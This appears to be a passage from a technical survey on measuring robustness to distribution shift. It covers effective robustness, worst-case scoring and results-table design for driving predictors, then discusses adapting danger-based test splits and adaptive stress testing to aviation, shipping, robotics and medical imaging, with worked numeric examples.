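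Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended geometric means for normalised results in *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on comparing computers. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric mean to combine errors across 100 forecasting tasks, so that its ranking doesn't depend on the baseline.

Using a geometric mean still leaves open how much weight each metric should get. Halving the collision rate offsets doubling the displacement error, though few passengers would consider the two changes equally important. ControlledShifts also counts final displacement error twice, once with the confidence penalty and once without.

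The size of the score still depends on the reference. Navarro and colleagues considered a reference that predicts every vehicle will continue at constant velocity. It is easier to understand than a trained network, but so weak that differences between good predictors would be less informative. They regard the choice of reference as an open problem.

### Doing better than expected

Taori and colleagues' measure, effective robustness, asks whether a system does better under shift than its familiar score predicts. They plotted familiar against shifted accuracy for 78 ordinary image classifiers and fitted a line, β. The effective robustness of a classifier is

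*ρ* = shifted accuracy − β(familiar accuracy).

Suppose ordinary classifiers with 80% accuracy on familiar images usually get 69% of shifted images right, and those with 90% usually get 83%. The classifier that went from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +6 points, and the one that went from 90% to 76% has −7. Comparing raw drops would put the weaker classifier at a disadvantage, because the usual drop is 11 points at 80% but only 7 at 90%.

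High effective robustness alone doesn't make a system useful. Some classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images scored 6.7 points above the line on a test of neighbouring video frames. But those based on one standard network were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted images than the same network with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also require an improvement in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

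Fail2Drive has enough results for a rough version of this test. The line is fitted to logits, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretch the scale near 0 and 100%. For the seven learned models in the first table, it is

logit(shifted success) = 0.575 × logit(familiar success) − 0.45.

| System | Familiar success | Predicted shifted success | Actual shifted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79% | 58% | 55% |
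| SimLingo with RoG-DAgger | 80% | 59% | 66% |
| BridgeDrive | 95% | 78% | 75% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95% | 78% | 85% |

BridgeDrive's high score on shifted routes is about what its score on familiar routes would predict. RoG-DAgger's corrective training and AutoAgent0's supervisor each raised a system's shifted-route score to about 7 points above what its score on familiar routes would predict.

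Seven models are too few to fit a reliable line. For a system with 95% familiar success, the 95% prediction range for shifted success runs from about 60% to 89%, so all of these results could be ordinary variation around the line. The stronger evidence is that each addition raised shifted success by 10 or 11 points while familiar success hardly changed. That comparison doesn't depend on the line, and it satisfies both of Taori and colleagues' requirements.

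The line also has to hold for the shift in question. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found strong correlations between performance on familiar and shifted data for many models and datasets, but weaker ones for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation. Driving data have many tracking errors, so the relation is worth checking there.

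The relation seems to hold in ControlledShifts. Ranking the five predictors by collision rate gives the same order on familiar and held-out scenes in all three benchmarks, and only one pair changes places when they are ranked by final displacement error.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines another difficulty, which is that a single "familiar" test isn't equally familiar to models trained on different datasets. A planner trained in Germany, for example, might seem unusually robust on German streets only because the American test used as the baseline was unfamiliar to it.

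### Averages and worst cases

Averaging over several shifts assumes that they measure something in common. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) gives some support for this. It found that a model's results on other shifted datasets predicted its error on a new one better than its error on familiar data did. But *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports less consistent results for language models. After adjusting for performance on familiar data, it found that models that did well on one shifted test tended to do well on some others and badly on the rest. Good results on unfamiliar roads may therefore be a poor guide to results on unfamiliar behaviour.

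An average can also hide an almost complete failure. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a robot arm from images and written instructions. One model kept about two-thirds of its usual success rate when the researchers reworded the instructions, made them vague or added typing errors, but only 0.4% of it when they added an irrelevant clause. Its average across the four changes was about 49%.

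Windmann and colleagues test each model under eight simulated sensor faults and report its error without faults, its error under its worst fault, and the ratio of the two. They found that none of these figures could replace the others. On air-quality data from Beijing, one model had the lowest error both without faults and under its worst fault, but another model degraded less.

Worst-case scores are less stable than averages because they are based on fewer tests. Across Fail2Drive's four categories of change, the lowest harmonic mean was 40.8 for HiP-AD, 40.4 for TransFuser++, 36.2 for PlanT 2.0 and 31.2 for SimLingo. TransFuser++ loses its overall lead of 6 points over HiP-AD on this measure, but a difference of 0.4 on a fraction of the 100 route pairs is too small to show that HiP-AD is more robust in the worst case. Adding categories to a benchmark can also lower a worst-case score but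 can't raise it, so these scores aren't comparable between benchmarks.

### What a results table should show

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting success rates with and without the disturbance before any ratio, then the results for each kind of disturbance. This order suits driving too. A useful table would contain:

- **Familiar and shifted results for each metric, in their original units.** Readers can calculate any drop or ratio from these, but can't recover them from a combined score. Collisions need their own column because no gain in displacement error should offset them.
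- **The drop, next to the levels.** It can reveal memorisation in systems with similar familiar scores. Between a good driver and a bad one it means little.
- **The same shifted scenes, scored by a copy of the model that trained on similar ones.** The difference between the copies shows how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity, as in the columns of the Argoverse 2 and Waymo table.
- **Each kind of shift separately.** An engineer who has to fix a planner needs to know whether it fails at blocked roads or at unusual roadworks.
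- **The range over at least three training runs, and a margin of error over scenarios.** Shchur and colleagues calculate such a margin by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the tasks and comparing the models again on each sample.

A combined score can still help sort a long leaderboard if it uses geometric means throughout and leaves out collisions. In choosing a system to put on the road, evaluators should give the most weight to results on the shifted scenes, starting with collisions, provided that those scenes resemble the conditions the system will meet. A small drop does not justify choosing a system that crashes more often in those scenes.

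## Using these methods in aviation, shipping, robotics and medicine

The formula *f*(*c*(*s*)) is not specific to roads, so a researcher could use a characterisation function to describe flights, ship encounters or tissue samples, hold out one end of the range of values, and compare each model with a reference. A researcher could also use a counterfactual probe wherever someone could plausibly have behaved differently. The parts specific to roads are the lanes a probe follows, the danger thresholds for measures such as time to collision, the assumptions about how drivers react, and the crash frequencies used to convert a failure rate into a risk.

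Navarro and colleagues propose aviation as a next step for both ControlledShifts and their scoring toolkit, but they have demonstrated them only on driving data. Aviation data would allow splits by weather and time of day, which driving datasets seldom include.

The full method needs four things from a new field:

- **A measurable precursor of harm.** Some quantity, like a shrinking gap, has to change before anyone gets hurt.
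- **Enough recorded cases.** The risky end of the data must be large enough to test on.
- **A plausible counterfactual.** Researchers must be able to say what a realistic mistake would have looked like and work out what would have followed.
- **Outcomes to validate against.** Without records of real harm, nobody can check whether a high score means danger.

Driving meets the first three conditions fairly well. Crash records exist for the fourth, but nobody has yet tested SafeShift's score on them.

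### Aircraft on the ground

Part of the method was used in aviation before ControlledShifts existed. In *Amelia*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2024) released more than two years of aircraft and ground vehicle movements at 48 US airports, recorded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The accompanying benchmark, Amelia-10, uses about a month of data from each of ten airports. A predictor receives 10 seconds of history and forecasts the next 50 seconds.

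Amelia adapted SafeShift's danger score to choose which aircraft to forecast. It kept speed, acceleration, jerk and the time to a conflict point, and added measures of lost separation between aircraft and of waiting near a hold line, the marking where an aircraft must stop before it enters a runway. Compared with random selection, the score reduced the share of stationary aircraft from 17.3% to 14.5% and the average distance to the nearest conflict point from 87 to 80 metres. These changes are small, and the score was designed to favour moving aircraft near conflict points, so they don't show that it can be used to find danger.

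High-scoring aircraft are much harder to forecast, though. *DESCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) tested its own predictor and the original Amelia-TF on randomly chosen aircraft and on the highest-scoring aircraft in each scene. The table gives the final displacement error after 50 seconds, averaged over the eight airports with results for both predictors in both tests.

| Predictor | Random aircraft | Highest-scoring aircraft |
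|---|---|---|
| Amelia-TF | 54.9 m | 105.4 m |
| DESCENT | 38.0 m | 66.9 m |

This tests difficulty more than unfamiliarity, because the high-scoring aircraft stayed in the training data. They also speed up and brake more, which makes any forecast less accurate. The benchmark's standard metrics measure only displacement, so the results don't show whether the predictors would miss a runway conflict.

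DESCENT's results also show that a design borrowed from driving can work poorly at an airport. Driving predictors usually receive the part of the map nearest the vehicle. But in 50 seconds a taxiing aircraft may move a few metres, while one taking off may cover kilometres. Prutsch and colleagues instead gave their predictor every taxiway and runway section the aircraft could reach. At three airports, this produced an average final error of 63 metres, compared with 92 metres when the predictor received everything within 300 metres and 141 metres with the 50 nearest sections.

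Holding out whole airports is the aviation equivalent of holding out cities. In the Amelia experiments, Navarro and colleagues trained one model on all ten airports and another on seven, then tested both on the three left out of the second model's training. Leaving them out raised the final error by 5% at New York's JFK, 19% in Los Angeles and 65% in New Orleans. New Orleans is the least busy of the ten and has only two runways, so a small, quiet airport isn't necessarily an easy one. The second model also had less training data overall, which may explain some of the increase.

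*Predicting Like A Pilot* (Patrikar, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduces TrajAir, a smaller dataset covering pilots who have to coordinate without a control tower. It contains weather reports and 111 days of aircraft tracks around one regional airport. The data would be suitable for testing shifts in weather, but not transfer to another airport.

### An illustration: missing a hold line

Nobody has published a danger split for runways, so this example uses invented numbers. An aircraft 40 metres long is taxiing at 8 m/s towards a runway. It is 120 metres from the hold line, which is 80 metres from the runway's centre line. Another aircraft is about to land on that runway. In the recording, the taxiing aircraft stops at the hold line and nothing happens.

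The probe keeps it moving at 8 m/s. Its nose reaches the centre line after 200 / 8 = 25 seconds, and its tail clears the line 5 seconds later. Let the gap be the time between its tail clearing the centre line and the landing aircraft reaching the same point, or zero if both would be there at once. A simple danger score is then 1 / (1 + gap).

| Landing aircraft reaches the crossing after | Score as recorded | Gap in the probe | Score in the probe |
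|---|---|---|---|
| 27 s | 0 | 0 s (collision) | 1.00 |
| 34 s | 0 | 4 s | 0.20 |
| 49 s | 0 | 19 s | 0.05 |

In the first row, the taxiing aircraft's nose reaches the centre line two seconds before the landing aircraft does. Two seconds would be enough for two small cars, but a long aircraft at taxiing speed is still in the way, so thresholds from driving don't apply. The landing crew would have 12 seconds from the moment the other aircraft crossed the hold line.

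If a month of recordings contained 10,000 such scenes, the researcher would rank them by the probe's score and hold out the top 1,500, or 15%. They should also exclude from the training data any scenes recorded in the same few minutes as the held-out ones, since these would show the same aircraft.

The driving probe also needs to be changed for aircraft already standing at the hold line. At constant speed they would stay there, so the probe would detect no danger. To represent an aircraft that enters the runway without permission, the probe would have to start it moving, with an acceleration copied from real runway crossings.

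Stopping at a hold line is also routine, much like joining a queue at a red light, so the probe might just select an airport's busiest hours. Navarro and colleagues suggest searching the FAA's data for reported incidents, which could help settle this. If the score works, the probe should have ranked situations in which aircraft entered a runway by mistake as risky.

### Aircraft in the air

Researchers have tested aircraft collision avoidance more thoroughly, using a method that searches for failures and accounts for how likely they are. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was accepted in 2018 as the successor to the older TCAS.

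The method controls what simulated pilots do when they have no instruction to follow. The search receives a reward if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and otherwise a penalty equal to their closest distance. At each step it also adds the log probability of the pilots' actions under a model based on radar data from the whole US airspace. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search favours the most likely route to a near collision. In most driving tests, by contrast, the attackers only have to avoid implausible movements.

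Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The encounters began in situations that were likely to end badly, and the search then steered them towards failure, so these figures aren't accident rates. In several of the near collisions, two aircraft passed through the same altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so the instruction sent them back towards each other. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received the same instruction, which didn't separate them vertically. This happened because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs, a flaw that the developers already knew about and were working on.

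The team also compared ACAS X directly with the older TCAS by searching for encounters in which one failed and the other didn't. Starting from 2,700 situations in each direction, they found failures unique to ACAS X in 10 and failures unique to TCAS in 22. A separate study estimated the actual difference in risk by simulating 75 million encounters without any search, and found that a near collision was 17% less likely with ACAS X. Using these methods together, engineers can learn both how often a system fails and why, which they can't learn from any single driving benchmark.

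The simulations assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. They also left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful, so some of the sudden manoeuvres are probably even rarer in real flight than in the simulations.

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) tests collision avoidance for small drones by running every simulated encounter twice, once with the avoidance system and once, for reference, with a drone that does nothing. Comparing the two runs separates the collisions the system prevented from those it caused, which a single collision rate would not show. The encounters aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results can't be read as a risk per flight.

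Aviation is the best candidate for these methods. It has agreed definitions of a near collision, large archives of ordinary traffic, and realistic mistakes to test. It also has a model of how often pilots take different actions in the air. The most important missing step on the ground is testing the danger score against real incidents.

### Ships

Ships approach each other slowly and often pass without touching, so a time to collision would usually be infinite. Navigators instead use the closest point of approach, the moment when two ships on steady courses are nearest to each other. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity. The formulas in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) for the time (TCPA) and distance (DCPA) then amount to

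TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² and DCPA = |**r** + TCPA × **v**|.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 4 m/s. A second ship is 2,400 metres further north and 1,300 metres to the east, heading west at 3 m/s. Relative to the first ship, the second moves at 4 m/s south and 3 m/s west, so the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is (2,400 × 4 + 1,300 × 3) / 25 = 540 seconds. By then, the second ship will be 240 metres ahead of the first and 320 metres to the west, a distance of 400 metres.

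Whether it is dangerous for ships to pass 400 metres apart depends on the ships and the place. *VORRT-COLREGs* (2021) notes that even large vessels may routinely pass within several hundred yards, and makes the minimum distance a setting that can reflect a captain's preference.

The international collision regulations (COLREGs) also determine which ship should act. In the example, the other ship is crossing from the right, so the northbound ship must give way and the other should hold its course. Ships that meet head-on should both turn right, but the regulations don't specify which angles count as head-on. According to *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), some studies use 5 degrees to either side and others use 15. A ship approaching at 10 degrees therefore counts as head-on in one test and crossing in another, so the same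 manoeuvre could pass one and fail the other.

The regulations also suggest a realistic counterfactual, in which a ship that should give way doesn't. An analysis of 513 reported collisions found that rule violations were the largest contributing factor, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) uses tracking records to reconstruct a 2015 collision off Japan in which the ship that should have given way took no action. SafeShift's constant-speed path describes this mistake well, perhaps better than it describes a distracted driver, because a ship carries on as before if nobody steers it away from danger.

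CommonOcean is a collection of test problems for autonomous vessels, each consisting of a starting position, a goal and the surrounding traffic. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, used it to test a model for simulating ships that follow the regulations, in 4,049 critical scenarios. In some, other ships followed recorded paths or paths that the researchers had designed to be dangerous. When every ship followed the model, none collided and about 97% reached their goals. This shows that the simulated traffic is orderly, which makes it useful for testing other software, but it provides little evidence about encounters with ships that break the rules.

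Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied adaptive stress testing to that problem. They trained a program to steer two other ships towards a vessel with a simplified avoidance system that turns right. The program caused a collision in 68 of 100 starting situations. When they changed the system to turn left, the same program caused a collision in only 19. After more training against both versions, it caused a collision in 55.

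Reusing the original attacks would have made turning left look much safer, although it breaks the head-on rule. The drop from 68 to 19 mostly shows that the attacker had learned one system's behavior. This is the strongest evidence so far that an adaptive test has to be repeated for each system, as with the attacks on driving software.

The method is less complete than the aviation version. It uses an assumed bell curve, rather than a model of how real ships behave, to discourage the attacker from turning sharply. The 100 starting situations were also the ones the attacker had trained on, and Sitorus and colleagues don't report whether a better avoidance system could have escaped. The collisions therefore can't be ranked by how likely or avoidable they are.

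A total collision count can also hide which encounters improved. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) compares two ways of using the same trained network over 7,600 simulated trips through anchorages. The better one reduced collisions by 95%, from 2,069 to 94. Most of the original collisions were with anchored ships, and these fell by 98%, from 1,837 to 38. Collisions with moving ships fell by only 76%, from 232 to 56. A test of the collision regulations should report collisions with moving ships separately, because an anchored ship doesn't manoeuvre.

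Shipping therefore has a good precursor and a good counterfactual, and accident reports could provide the outcomes. Recordings may not contain enough close encounters to test on, however. Researchers could combine tracking data from many ports, but they would have to check whether a distance that is alarming in open water is normal in a harbour.

### Robots

Tests for robot arms have adopted distribution shift more successfully than safety scoring. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions differ very slightly. Models that control the arm from camera images and written instructions succeeded more than 90% of the time on these tests.

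LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. When the target object moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, two models, OpenVLA and pi0, failed every time. A third, pi0.5, still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with changed positions, pi0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two scored zero. This difference had not shown up in the standard test.

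The models had memorised movements. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place, and when they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still carried out the original task. A small drop in performance when instructions are reworded is therefore misleading, because a model that ignores its instructions will seem perfectly robust to rewording. Testers can detect this by changing the requested task and checking that the robot's behaviour changes too.

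The models also failed to combine familiar skills. One model could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when asked to do both. LongComp's closed-world test, in which familiar conditions occur in new combinations, showed a much milder version of this problem in driving.

Researchers still used LIBERO-PRO in 2026. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) runs 200 attempts on it for each combination of task group and type of change, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for a success rate near 50%.

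None of these tests measures danger. LIBERO-PRO counts a failure in which the robot misses a bottle the same as one in which the arm knocks over a pan of hot oil. For robots that work near people, a danger score could use the distance to the nearest person, the closing speed and the force of a possible impact. A natural probe would be someone reaching into the robot's path. These measures have clear physical meanings, so the first and third conditions are achievable. Robotics lacks a large shared collection of recordings with people in them, along with reports of injuries and near misses.

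### Medicine

A medical model can do well in one hospital and badly in another. WILDS, a collection of tests that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes one for detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using microscope images from five hospitals. Models trained on three of the hospitals were right about 93% of the time on new images from those three, but only about 70% of the time on images from a hospital kept for the final test. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, and the models had partly learned those differences.

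This is a split by place, like holding out a city or an airport, and fits the general form easily. Navarro and colleagues cite WILDS as one inspiration for their robustness score. A danger split is much harder to build in medicine, because there is no direct equivalent of time to collision.

Time to collision works because vehicles keep moving in roughly predictable ways and the harm follows within seconds. A tissue image has no speed or direction, and no simple formula connects it with harm to the patient. If a model misses a tumour, the harm depends on how fast the tumour grows, whether a doctor notices the mistake, and what treatment is available, and it may take years to appear.

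One partial replacement is severity-weighted error, which weights each mistake by the harm it is likely to cause. Suppose two models screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and doctors judge that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 150 | 84% | 10 × 20 + 150 = 350 |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 95% | 30 × 20 + 20 = 620 |

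Model B is more accurate, but model A does less harm. The harm ranking reverses if a missed cancer is less than 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers should therefore publish separate counts of missed cancers and false alarms, so that each hospital can apply its own weights.

Severity-weighted error measures a model's performance, though, and a danger split needs a scenario score that doesn't depend on the model. In diagnosis, the closest equivalent would be the expected harm to a patient if the diagnosis were wrong or late. A fast-growing, treatable cancer would score high because a delay could make it incurable, while a slow-growing one in a very old patient might score low. Vital signs in intensive care are closer to the driving measures, since heart rate, breathing and blood pressure often change in the hours before a patient gets worse.

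Counterfactuals are also much harder to estimate in medicine. A probe can move a car along its lane and calculate what it would hit, but nobody can calculate as directly what would have happened to a patient if treatment had started a month later. Comparing patients treated early with those treated late can mislead, because doctors tend to treat the sickest people first, which may make early treatment seem to cause worse results.

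Harm is easier to study in medicine than in driving because it is more common. Hospitals record outcomes for many patients, including those whose diagnosis was missed, while driving datasets contain almost no crashes. For now, medical researchers can hold out hospitals, scanners and groups of patients, and report missed cases by severity. Before they hold out the cases scored as most dangerous, as SafeShift does, they should check that a high score predicts worse outcomes after a wrong or late diagnosis among patients who were initially equally ill.
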